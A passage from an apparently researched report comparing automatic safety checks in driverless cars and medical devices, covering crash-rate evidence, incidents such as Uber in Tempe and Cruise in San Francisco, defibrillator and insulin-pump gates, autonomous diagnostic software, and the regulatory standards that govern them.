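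The fixed part consists of rules that Aurora calls invariants, such as stopping at red lights, staying on the roadway and not avoiding one collision by causing another. They matter most in rare situations, where there are few expert examples to learn from. But *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024) gives a lane change as an example of a decision that no simple set of rules can settle. Aurora uses the learned part to judge whether a gap is large enough, or whether another driver is slowing down to make room. A gate for the merging car would mostly need to make these same judgments.

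Aurora's lorry blocks a badly ranked trajectory by taking a better one. Aurora has not published whether breaking an invariant rules out a trajectory or only lowers its rank, or what happens if every proposed trajectory breaks one.

A separate fault management system monitors the hardware and software for faults. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), it responds to a serious fault by pulling the vehicle over, preferably off the motorway. It could catch a failing sensor or a burst tyre, but the vehicle can still misjudge a merge when nothing is faulty.

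### Mobileye's Guardian

Mobileye uses RSS as a fixed limit on how its cars may drive. For decisions with more than two possible answers, such as where the lane runs, Mobileye describes a design with three parts. The Primary generates a trajectory, and the Guardian checks whether it is valid. If the Guardian rejects it, the car follows the trajectory from the Fallback, a second driving system.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state that if each part fails with probability ε, and the failures are independent, the combined error is of the order of ε². The result follows from adding up the three ways to fail:

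- the Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it, with probability ε²;
- the Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects it and the Fallback is also wrong, with probability ε²(1 − ε);
- the Primary is right, but the Guardian rejects it and the Fallback is wrong, also with probability ε²(1 − ε).

The total is just under 3ε², exactly as for a majority vote among three sensors. If each part fails in one situation in 1,000, the combination fails in about three in a million. As with glare and the merging car, a shared cause such as heavy spray could make the true rate much higher.

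The published rule also does not check the Fallback's trajectory, whereas the gate in the design by Mehmood and colleagues tests a backup plan before relying on it. Mobileye has not published the Guardian's thresholds or error rates, or how much of it is learned.

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 uses several sensor channels to decide when to switch to a fallback trajectory. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), each channel computes its own safety limit, and the car switches when its state violates two or more of these limits. If three channels each gave a false alarm 1% of the time, independently, requiring two violations would cut the false alarm rate to about 0.03%. However, a danger that only one channel can detect would not trigger the fallback.

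### What the published safety cases leave out

Zoox combines the risks from its driving software, vehicle and operations into one estimate, expressed as miles per collision, injury and fatality. It compares this estimate with human crash data adjusted for the speeds of the roads it uses, and the estimate must meet a target before any safety-relevant change goes into service. Readers can examine this method, but they cannot tell whether the fleet meets the target because, as The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out, Zoox publishes neither the target nor its fleet's current figure.

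Zoox accepts that an average rate can hide rare emergencies, so it also requires its car to do at least as well as a nominal human driver in a set of simulated emergencies. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects to models that measure only the reaction once a child appears from behind a vehicle and ignore whether the car should already have slowed down.

Aurora reconstructed fatal lorry crashes between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. In 29 of them, its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and in simulation it avoided all 29. By the rule of three, this result is still consistent with the system failing in about one such crash in ten. These simulations also can't reveal new kinds of crash that the system might cause.

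Waymo's published argument is broader and concerns the readiness of the whole service. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains how Waymo determines that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, and *Safe to deploy* (Waymo, 2025) presents the criteria the company uses before deployment.

Outside reviewers have mostly examined how companies manage safety. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Aurora's safety management system in 2024, and Mobileye (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's system in March 2026. Neither finding includes a miss rate for a gate. Aurora's chief executive sits on the board of Edge Case, a safety consultancy that has worked with Aurora on risk assessment. Edge Case states that he has no influence over the content of its reports, but an assessor without that connection would be more convincing.

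### Can a remote assistant override the check?

When a vehicle encounters a situation it cannot resolve, such as an unusual road closure, it can contact a person in a control centre. Aurora's specialists see the lorry's sensor feeds and suggest what to do. They cannot drive the lorry, and it follows a suggestion only if its own software determines that it can do so safely. Zoox's remote staff may approve or propose a route, while the car remains responsible for the driving. Zoox's risk estimate includes mistakes by these staff and failures of their tools. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a similar arrangement, in which staff respond to the car's queries and the car stays in control.

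According to these accounts, a remote assistant cannot make a car take an action that the onboard check predicts will cause a collision. But the assistant can supply information that the check relies on. If the assistant wrongly reports that a school bus does not have its stop signals on, the software will not apply the rule against passing it. The software still makes the final decision, but it does so using false information. A safety case should therefore treat remote answers as an input with an error rate, as Zoox does.

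### Crash rates compared with human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published comparison of a driverless company's crashes with human crash rates. It found that Waymo's vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers in the same cities (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). The interval is wide because such crashes are rare.

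In December 2025, Waymo claimed a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes, based on well over 100 million driverless miles. Its post did not describe the method. By August 2026, the company had driven more than 200 million miles.

The crash figures for human drivers come largely from police reports, which miss many minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. They also have to adjust for where the cars drive, because a mile in central San Francisco is riskier than one in a quiet suburb. Waymo employees did much of this work.

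A study of insurance claims avoids some of these problems. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) found that Waymo vehicles had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles over 25.3 million miles. Staff at the insurer Swiss Re worked on the study with Waymo. Claims depend on legal liability, so not every crash leads to one, but the result agrees with the crash data.

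Together these are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the places they serve. They are weaker evidence about deaths, because even 200 million miles without a death would fall short of the 275 million that RAND calculated are needed to show that a fleet is no deadlier than US drivers were in 2013.

Zoox has far less evidence. In Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), the company said that three million miles gave it high confidence in its predictions. That confidence may be justified for minor collisions, but at the 2013 rate US drivers would average only 0.03 deaths over that distance. NHTSA had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026. Fault cannot be determined from that count, and dividing it by three million miles would give a misleading collision rate if it includes test cars whose miles are not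 in the total.

None of these figures measures the gate alone. A fleet whose controller proposes a deadly action every million miles, and whose gate stops nine in ten, would have one deadly failure every ten million miles. So would a fleet whose controller proposes a deadly action every ten million miles and whose gate stops none. Road design, remote staff and the reactions of other drivers also affect these figures.

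To show how well its gate works, a company would have to publish how often the gate intervenes and what would have happened otherwise. *SafetyNet* (2021) tested what happens without intervention in simulation, by running a learned planner with and without a fallback layer. The layer cut collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. These results are weak evidence about current robotaxis, but the same comparison on a current system would be more informative about its gate than another 100 million miles of crash statistics.

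### Uber in Tempe: a delay to avoid false alarms

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, the system then delayed hard braking for one second while it checked the danger and gave the safety driver a chance to act.

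At about 43 mph, the car had roughly 23 metres left. Stopping at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² would have taken 26 metres, even if the brakes had reached full force instantly. With immediate full braking, the car would still have hit her, but at about 15 mph instead of 39. After the one-second delay, the crash was unavoidable, and the system's rule in that case was to sound an alarm and slow gently. A fallback that brakes hard only when it can prevent a crash misses the chance to make an unavoidable crash survivable.

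The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and the NTSB named this failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. Perception, threshold, fallback and human supervision all failed. The delay is especially important because it was meant to prevent needless blocks.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, and its system avoided the collision in 17. These were the manufacturer's own simulations, but they suggest that a separate, simpler check might have saved Herzberg.

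### Cruise in San Francisco: a dangerous fallback

In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

Cruise commissioned an inquiry from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Exponent, the taxi wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian, although part of her legs was in a camera's view. The taxi was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised they had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

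A detection failure led the car to choose the wrong fallback. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a live lane, but here staying still was safer. The car needed to check the fallback as carefully as any other movement, including whether someone might be underneath. The car began pulling over too soon for remote staff to prevent it.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software to keep them stationary in such cases. In its recall report, the company estimated that a similar crash with a serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had driven only about five million miles, so a good crash record would not have revealed the fault.

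NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a related problem at Zoox, whose cars could start moving when they no longer detected a person lying right beside them. Zoox had a separate system that detected impacts and alerted remote staff, but it would not help a person before the car touched them.

### Waymo and the school buses

US states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 violations by Waymo cars during the school year.

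Waymo updated the software on about 3,000 vehicles in November 2025 and issued a recall for them in December. The Austin school district reported more violations after the update, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings on one incident that month, the car stopped and asked a remote assistant whether a school bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

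In that incident, human supervision failed and the on-board check did not correct the mistake. The earlier cases look different. Some cars stopped or slowed for the bus before passing it, which suggests that they had detected it but misjudged its signals or when they were allowed to continue. The fallback could simply have been to remain stopped.

Waymo's validation layer supposedly enforces traffic laws such as stopping for school buses, but Waymo vehicles reportedly violated this law in Austin. The layer may have lacked the rule, received wrong information about the bus's signals or applied the rule incorrectly, and Waymo has not published which. The reported violations injured nobody, so a comparison of injury crashes would not include them.

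## How are automatic gates in medical devices tested and approved?

The public record on automatic gates is much better for medical devices than for driverless cars. Makers of defibrillators have to measure error rates for each type of heart rhythm, and the US regulator, the FDA, publishes the results. Driverless car companies do not publish error rates for their onboard checks. The medical evidence also includes learned gates that act without a person approving each action.

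### Whether to shock a heart

An automated external defibrillator (AED) is a device that bystanders can use when somebody collapses. Its pads pick up the heart's electrical signal, and an algorithm determines whether a shock could help. The algorithm Philips (2017) describes for its AEDs checks for good pad contact and interference before it analyzes the rhythm. A shock can end ventricular fibrillation (VF), in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, and some very fast forms of ventricular tachycardia (VT). It does not help in asystole, in which the heart has no electrical activity, and it can disrupt a normal rhythm.

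A defibrillator's proposed action is always a shock, so nearly all the judgement lies in the gate's decision to permit or block it. The gate can err by permitting a shock to a heart that should not have one, or by withholding one from a patient in ventricular fibrillation (VF), which is often the deadlier error. The fallback is chest compressions, which only delay the patient's decline. *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* (Beckers, Fries and colleagues, 2005) cites an estimate that each minute without treatment lowers the survival rate by a further 10%.

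Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar (2010), in *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs*, note that most AEDs have one fixed cut-off, which the manufacturer chooses. The FDA, where all three worked, looks at the resulting error rates.

### The 1997 goals

The American Heart Association (AHA) set the standard for those error rates in 1997, when it published performance goals for AED algorithms. The table gives these goals alongside the results for the Jewel, a chest-worn defibrillator that the FDA approved in April 2025. The Jewel's rhythm detector is a learned gate because it uses a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees trained on data. The figures come from the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025).

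| Rhythm | Right decision | Samples needed | Goal for correct decisions | Goal for lower confidence limit | Jewel's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse VF | Shock | 200 | Over 90% | Over 87% | 99.5% of 203 |
| Rapid VT | Shock | 50 | Over 75% | Over 67% | 100% of 53 |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | 100 | Over 99% | Over 97% | 100% of 135 |
| Other organised rhythms | No shock | 30 | Over 95% | Over 88% | 100% of 51 |
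| Asystole | No shock | 100 | Over 95% | Over 92% | 97% of 100 |

The goals are strictest for a normal rhythm. A device tested on the minimum of 100 normal recordings must classify all of them correctly, since 99 out of 100 is not over 99%. Krauthamer and colleagues attribute the different goals to the risks and benefits of shocking each rhythm. The AHA tolerates almost one miss in ten for VF, presumably in part because an AED checks again, usually after two minutes of compressions, whereas a shock cannot be undone.

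Borderline rhythms have no pass mark, so the developer only has to report the results for fine ventricular fibrillation, which has a weaker signal, and slower ventricular tachycardia. The goals apply only to recordings without interference, and three experts should agree on the rhythm in each recording. A gate can therefore meet every goal without being tested on the cases that doctors find hard.

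The AHA kept the rhythm goals unchanged when it updated its defibrillation guidelines in 2005, and national and international standards use them. The stated purpose of a draft amendment to the international defibrillator standard, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2024), is to align it with newer general standards, so it probably leaves the goals unchanged too. Nobody has set separate goals for children, so *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of cardiac arrests in children, had to use the adult ones.

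The whole test of the Jewel's detector used 701 recordings, one per person, collected separately from the training data. That is far fewer than the 30,000 dangerous cases in the driving example. By the rule of three, even with no errors on 135 normal rhythms, the true rate of wrong decisions on normal rhythms could still be as high as about 2%. That rate is tolerable for an ordinary AED because bystanders attach it only to people who have collapsed. The FDA's *Avive Automated External Defibrillator (AED) System*, which covers a fully automatic model, rules out using it on anyone conscious or responsive.

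### A learned gate that a patient wears all day

The Jewel monitors people who are mostly well, so at the same accuracy, a much larger share of its detections would be false. Krauthamer and colleagues calculate that if 23% of patients with an apparent cardiac arrest have a shockable rhythm, an AED that detects 90% of those rhythms and wrongly advises a shock for 1% of the others is right 96% of the time when it advises a shock. A wearable device records almost only harmless rhythms. If it classified every five-second stretch of signal, or 17,280 a day, and got 1% wrong, it would produce about 173 false readings a day.

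The Jewel sounds an alarm only after its detector has classified several stretches of heart rhythm in a row as shockable. It then analyses the rhythm for a further period and waits another eight seconds, during which the patient can press a button to defer the shock. If nobody presses the button, the device delivers the shock.

The patient supervises the gate rather than confirming its decisions. This works well because a patient in ventricular fibrillation (VF) loses consciousness and cannot press the button, while a patient with a false alarm is usually awake and can. It works less well for someone who sleeps through the alarm.

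The main trial ran at 29 American sites. Its effectiveness goal was fewer than 2 inappropriate shocks per 100 patient-months. Among the 290 patients in the analysis, the rate was 0.36, with an upper confidence limit of 1.53. Those figures imply about two inappropriate shocks in about 560 patient-months. The rate excludes false alarms that patients cancelled before a shock.

The trial provides far less evidence about missed arrests. Nine patients had an appropriate shock, and eight of the shocks worked. Even if the detector had caught all nine of nine arrests, its true detection rate could be as low as 72%. The FDA cited the small sample, the rarity of events and the use of machine learning as reasons for a "robust post market study". The study should collect at least 200 episodes of VT or VF, and will also report false alarms and how many of them patients averted. The FDA therefore accepted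 a learned gate based on laboratory evidence that it detects arrests and clinical evidence that it seldom shocks people wrongly, with clinical evidence on detection promised for later.

Other learned classifiers have mostly stayed in research. *A review of progress and an advanced method for shock advice algorithms* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Le, 2022) cites reports that traditional threshold methods fall short of the AHA goals and that learned ones detect shockable rhythms much better. Those reports may be accurate for methods in the academic literature, but tests on real patients show that the reports describe the AEDs on sale poorly.

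### Reading a heart during chest compressions

Chest compressions distort the heart's electrical signal, so a conventional automated external defibrillator (AED) prompts the rescuer to stop while it analyses the rhythm. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) evaluates an algorithm that starts analysing the rhythm while compressions continue. The Paris Fire Brigade used it on 285 patients. Some of the researchers work for Schiller, which makes the device.

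The algorithm first looks for a shockable rhythm during chest compressions, then confirms it in a five-second analysis after the rescuer stops. The first step detected 380 of 409 cases of ventricular fibrillation, but it also wrongly flagged 72 of 535 cases of asystole and 45 of 930 other harmless or untreatable rhythms. The second step rejected all 72 asystole cases and 42 of the 45 others, leaving three false shock recommendations among the 1,465 cases in these two groups.

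A second check of this kind can only withdraw permission given by the first step, so it could not recover the 29 cases of VF that the first step had missed. It also rejected six cases that the first step had detected, which lowered detection from 92.9% to 91.4%. False flags led to at least one unnecessary break in compressions, typically of ten seconds, for 76 of the 271 patients with such an analysis. Including the ordinary analyses, the device detected 94.9% of VF and met the AHA goals, which is a good result because those goals were written for clean signals.

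Didon and colleagues found no evidence that any AED on the market used a learned method to analyse rhythms during compressions. One line of research instead uses learning to clean the signal before it is analysed. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* describes a neural network that filters out compression artifacts and passes the result to an FDA-approved classifier. The classifier is unchanged, but its accuracy depends on the learned filter, much as the accuracy of a time-to-collision rule in automated driving depends on learned perception.

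A gate can also err when the signal is clean. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (2018) describes a 47-year-old man for whom an AED at first correctly withheld a shock. During further analysis, his main heartbeats paused, leaving only the small waves of atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's upper chambers. The algorithm mistook these waves for VF, and he received a shock.

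### Does it matter who presses the button?

In a semi-automatic AED, the algorithm advises a shock and a person presses the button to deliver it, while a fully automatic AED delivers the shock itself. Some products, such as the Powerheart G3 described in the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, come in both versions.

The bystander who presses the shock button can check that nobody is touching the patient, but cannot read an electrocardiogram and so cannot check the algorithm's decision. Pressing the button therefore does not confirm that decision, although it appears to. The AHA goals apply to the rhythm decision, which is the same whether the bystander or the device triggers the shock.

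Beckers and colleagues compared semi-automatic and automatic defibrillators in a simulated emergency with 236 first-year medical students, 118 on each device. On their first attempt, students took an average of 78 seconds to deliver a shock with the semi-automatic device and 85 seconds with the automatic one. After a 15-minute lecture, the averages fell to 55 and 60 seconds. The automatic device waited three seconds longer by design, which explains only part of the difference in times. On the first attempt, 92% of students with the semi-automatic device and 96% with the automatic one delivered a shock safely.

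The automatic device also produced a new kind of failure. At the second attempt, three students became confused by its voice prompts, looked for a shock button and switched the device off. These results suggest that removing the person's decision will not necessarily make a system faster, and that the instructions have to change along with the automation. The test used a manikin and a training device, so it does not show which type of device saves more lives.

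### Trials that compare thresholds

Implanted defibrillators operate without a bystander. They traditionally use fixed rules, such as a heart rate above a limit for a given number of beats. Randomised trials have tested these thresholds, whereas automated driving has no such trials. *Closed-Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* (AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ones.

The MADIT-RIT trial compared conventional defibrillator settings in 1,500 patients with two stricter ones, which required either a higher heart rate or a longer wait before treatment. The share of patients who received inappropriate treatment fell from 20% to about 4%. The higher rate limit also cut the risk of death by more than half. In another trial, ADVANCE III, devices that waited for 30 fast beats out of 40 gave 5.1 inappropriate shocks per 100 patient-years, compared with 11.6 for devices that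 waited for 18 out of 24. Patients did not faint or die more often with the longer wait.

The extra wait lasts only a few seconds. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe also aimed to avoid false alarms, but it used up time in which hard braking could have softened the impact. The value of waiting depends on how likely the danger is to pass without intervention, and a fast heart rhythm often stops by itself, unlike a car closing on a pedestrian. AbuBaha and colleagues conclude that designers should tune implanted defibrillators for protection rather than speed. That is sound for those devices, but it would be dangerous to apply it to gates in general.

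### Automated insulin delivery

An insulin pump's gate makes a decision every few minutes, for years. Control-IQ, which Tandem Diabetes Care sells with its pumps, uses a model to forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead, then adjusts insulin according to fixed thresholds and caps. It reduces background insulin if the forecast is below 112.5 mg/dL, stops it below 70, and increases it above 160. If the forecast is above 180, it can add a correction dose at most once an hour. That dose is 60% of the calculated amount, up to a maximum of six units.

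When the FDA authorised Control-IQ in December 2019, it created a new category, the interoperable automated glycemic controller. Devices in this category must meet "special controls", which are requirements specific to a type of device. The manufacturer has to provide:

- clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic use;
- a study showing that people can use the device safely;
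- specifications for the sensors and pumps that may connect to it;
- evidence that treatment stays safe when a connection fails and when it returns.

The FDA can also require data collection after launch. The special controls do not set a glucose level at which the pump must suspend insulin, or a maximum rate of dangerous lows. The FDA decides for each device whether the evidence is adequate.

Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) reported the pivotal trial of Control-IQ in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. They randomly assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor without automatic control. The share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Control-IQ also reduced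 the time below 70 mg/dL by about 13 minutes a day.

Nobody in either group had a severe low, one that requires another person's help. But 112 people over six months provide only 56 patient-years, so the result is still consistent with a rate of five severe lows per 100 patient-years. One person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous consequence of too little insulin, after the tube delivering the insulin failed, a failure that no threshold on glucose forecasts can prevent.

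The trial tested the controller and gate together, but an earlier one, PROLOG, came closer to testing a gate alone. Forlenza, Li and colleagues (2018) gave 103 people a pump that suspended insulin when it predicted low blood glucose, and compared their results with the feature to their results during three weeks without it. Their glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 2.6% of the time with the feature and 3.2% without it, and their average glucose did not rise. The same kind of comparison would be very useful for a driverless car. It is feasible for a pump because mild lows are common and seldom do lasting harm, so three weeks of data are enough.

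The marketed systems contain less machine learning than their publicity may suggest. Control-IQ's forecast uses a model of how the body handles glucose and insulin. Omnipod 5, from Insulet, adjusts its dosing to the patient's recent total daily insulin. The iLet, from Beta Bionics, starts from body weight alone and then adapts to the patient. These systems learn about one person within a structure that engineers designed, unlike a neural network that learned from thousands of patients when to allow a dose. Their clinical record is therefore weak evidence of how the learned dose calculators in recent research would perform.

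### A diagnosis that no clinician has read

Software can also act by releasing a result. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first AI system the agency had allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. It can wrongly send home a patient who needs treatment or needlessly refer a healthy one to a specialist.

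Before making a diagnosis, the software applies a separate gate that checks image quality and prompts the operator to retake poor images. If the retaken images are still not good enough, the software gives no result and the patient needs a specialist's examination, which is a good fallback.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial, which enrolled 900 people at ten clinics. Experts at an independent reading centre made the reference diagnoses from more detailed images than the software received. The goals, set in advance, were to detect the disease in more than 85% of patients who had it (the sensitivity) and rule it out in more than 82.5% of those who did not (the specificity).

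The software detected 173 of 198 patients with disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of 621 without it (89.5%). Both figures exceeded the goals, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to about 82%, so the true value could be below the 85% goal. The AHA's approach is stricter in this respect because it also sets a goal for the lower confidence limit. Of the 581 patients whose IDx-DR result was to come back in a year, 25 (about one in 23) had disease that needed attention.

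### What happens to the rejected cases?

The reading centre could diagnose 852 patients, but IDx-DR gave a result for only 819 of them. The percentages above exclude the other 33. The table shows how much they could change the results in the two extreme cases, where all 33 had the disease or none did.

| How the 33 count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| As errors, if all had disease | 74.9% | 89.5% |
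| As errors, if none had disease | 87.4% | 85.0% |
| As referrals, if all had disease | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| As referrals, if none had disease | 87.4% | 85.0% |

Patients without a result should see a specialist, so it makes sense to count the 33 as referrals. The software then meets both goals whatever their diagnoses. If clinics fail to follow up those patients, the second row is closer to the truth, and the software could miss a quarter of the disease cases. The software's safety therefore depends on whether each clinic arranges the appointments.

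An AED cannot refer an undecided case to a specialist. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* leaves out recordings for which its two classifications disagree and reports their share separately. Suppose a device analyses 100 cases of VF, detects 78, misses two and cannot decide on 20. Leaving out the undecided cases gives a sensitivity of 97.5%, but if the device withholds a shock whenever it cannot decide, only 78% of the patients get one. Because the paper reports the undecided share, readers can at least correct for this.

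Researchers also exclude cases when they test a device. Didon and colleagues left out 362 of 3,506 analyses from the Paris patients, including recordings on which three doctors could not agree. The AED still had to decide whether to shock in those cases, but its decisions could not be scored because there was no correct answer to compare them with.

### ChestLink

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report on a chest X-ray, without a human reader, when it is highly confident that the X-ray is normal. This confidence check is the gate, and the fallback is a radiologist, who reads the remaining X-rays. In 2022, ChestLink received the CE mark that allows sale in the European Union.

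Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on chest X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. Radiologists classified 1,100 of the X-rays as abnormal for the study. ChestLink withheld 1,090 of these from automatic reporting, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It would have reported 120 of the 429 normal X-rays without a radiologist, or 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study.

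The 99.1% is high partly because the software would have released so few X-rays. It would have released 130, ten of them abnormal. Releasing 130 at random would still have held back 91.5% of the abnormal X-rays, though it would have let through about 94 of them, compared with ChestLink's ten. But one in 13 of the reports that ChestLink would have issued as normal was wrong, and that error rate matters more than the 99.1% to patients who receive such a report.

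Only one of the ten errors involved a critical finding. The radiologists' original reports identified just 72% of the abnormal X-rays and 94% of the critical ones. Almost three-quarters of these hospital patients had an abnormal X-ray. In a healthier group, a far smaller share of the released reports would be wrong if the software performed equally well.

The case for releasing normal reports is therefore reasonable, although the saving was small. Hillis, Visser and colleagues still treat such use as an open question in *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* (2024). They want regulators to settle when autonomy is acceptable and how the software should pass cases back to a clinician.

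### What the standards require

Three international standards set most of the engineering requirements. One of them, ISO 14971, covers risk management and requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, reduce the risks and judge what remains. To reduce a risk, the manufacturer has to consider safer design first, then protective measures such as a gate, and finally warnings. Because ISO 14971 applies to every kind of medical device, it sets no acceptable level of risk. The manufacturer has to define and justify its own criteria, much as the developer of an automated vehicle does.

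IEC 62304 covers how manufacturers develop and maintain software. It sorts software into three classes by the harm it could cause, with class C for possible death or serious injury, and requires more documentation and testing for the higher classes. Following the standard helps show that the software meets its specification. A random forest can meet its specification and still mistake a harmless rhythm for VF, because no specification lists the right answer for every heartbeat. Evidence about the model's errors has to come from tests such as the AHA's.

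IEC 60601-1-10 applies to devices that measure a bodily variable and adjust treatment to keep it near a target. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (Avital, Snider and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that measures blood pressure and changes the flow of fluid into a vein. The standard requires the manufacturer to analyse how the controller responds to disturbances and faults and to define a fallback mode. It covers insulin controllers but not software that reads X-rays, because that software controls nothing in the body.

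Avital and colleagues describe a sequence of tests for such systems:

1. Computer simulations run the controller on many virtual patients, cheaply and quickly.
2. Bench tests add the real pump and sensor.
3. Animal studies add a living body, though not a human one.
4. Trials on healthy volunteers add human responses, within ethical limits.
5. Clinical trials test the whole system on patients.

Each testing step is more realistic than the last but covers fewer cases. Rare failures are therefore easiest to find in simulation, where the evidence is least convincing. Developers of automated vehicles face the same difficulty. All ten fluid systems in the review either only advised a clinician or worked towards a target that a person had set.

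The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is not binding, and neither is its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices. The draft recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its data, test it on data independent of the training set, report results for relevant groups of patients with confidence intervals, and plan how to monitor performance after launch. A manufacturer may also submit a plan for later changes to the model with its application. The Jewel's evidence has gaps when compared with the draft's recommendations. The FDA notes that demographic information on the Jewel's recordings was limited, and the main trial had no analyses by sex, age or race.

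In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation and continued follow-up after sale. EU guidance from 2020 on medical software divides the evidence into three parts: a sound link between the output and the medical condition, technical performance, and clinical performance in the intended use. For learned devices that need outside assessment, the AI Act adds duties such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Guidance from June 2025 explains how manufacturers can meet both laws with a single set of documents.

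### Threshold, algorithm or clinical result?

Regulators usually judge what a gate does at the threshold the manufacturer has chosen. They rarely judge the threshold separately or require an explanation of how the model reaches its decisions. Wellnhofer (2022) sums up medical regulation in *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, writing that effectiveness depends on validating the device for its intended use and safety depends on managing its risks.

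The evidence varies with the device. For AEDs, regulators rely on the algorithm's decisions on a library of recordings, because cardiac arrests are too rare and too urgent to test each new version in a large trial. For Control-IQ, the main evidence was patients' glucose levels. The evidence for IDx-DR falls in between, because its trial measured diagnoses in real clinics but did not follow patients to see whether the software saved their sight. The Jewel needed evidence from both recordings and patients, since testing on recordings provides little information about false alarms over weeks of wear.

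The FDA puts high-risk devices such as defibrillators through premarket approval, its most demanding process. Control-IQ and IDx-DR took the "de novo" route, which is for new types of moderate-risk devices and creates special controls for later devices of the same type. Manufacturers of those later devices can seek ordinary clearance by comparing them with the original. Hillis and colleagues report criticism that some AI devices perform different tasks from the devices their manufacturers compare them with.

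Some of the FDA's requirements don't take a device's threshold into account. According to Hillis and colleagues, one category of software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue needs an "area under the curve" above 0.95, which is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. Because this measure covers every possible threshold, a device could meet the requirement and still use a threshold that misses too many cases. This matters less when a radiologist will eventually read every scan, but it would make the measure a poor test for a gate like ChestLink's.

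The EU sets no minimum performance for such software. The figures a manufacturer must reach depend on what it claims, and one of about 40 private or public "notified bodies" assesses those figures. Hillis and colleagues found that three chest X-ray products had EU marks for 124, 10 and 15 findings, while the FDA had cleared the same algorithms for five, two and one. The wider European permissions could reflect better access to useful software or weaker scrutiny, and the counts alone don't show which. A hospital that wants to use ChestLink still has to find out how many of its own patients' X-rays the software would release reports for, and how many of those reports would be wrong.

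## What happens when a learned gate is retrained?

The test results that support a learned gate's approval come from one version of it at one threshold. Developers then collect more data, retrain the model and adjust the threshold. How much of the old evidence still applies depends on what they changed.

### How a small change undoes earlier evidence

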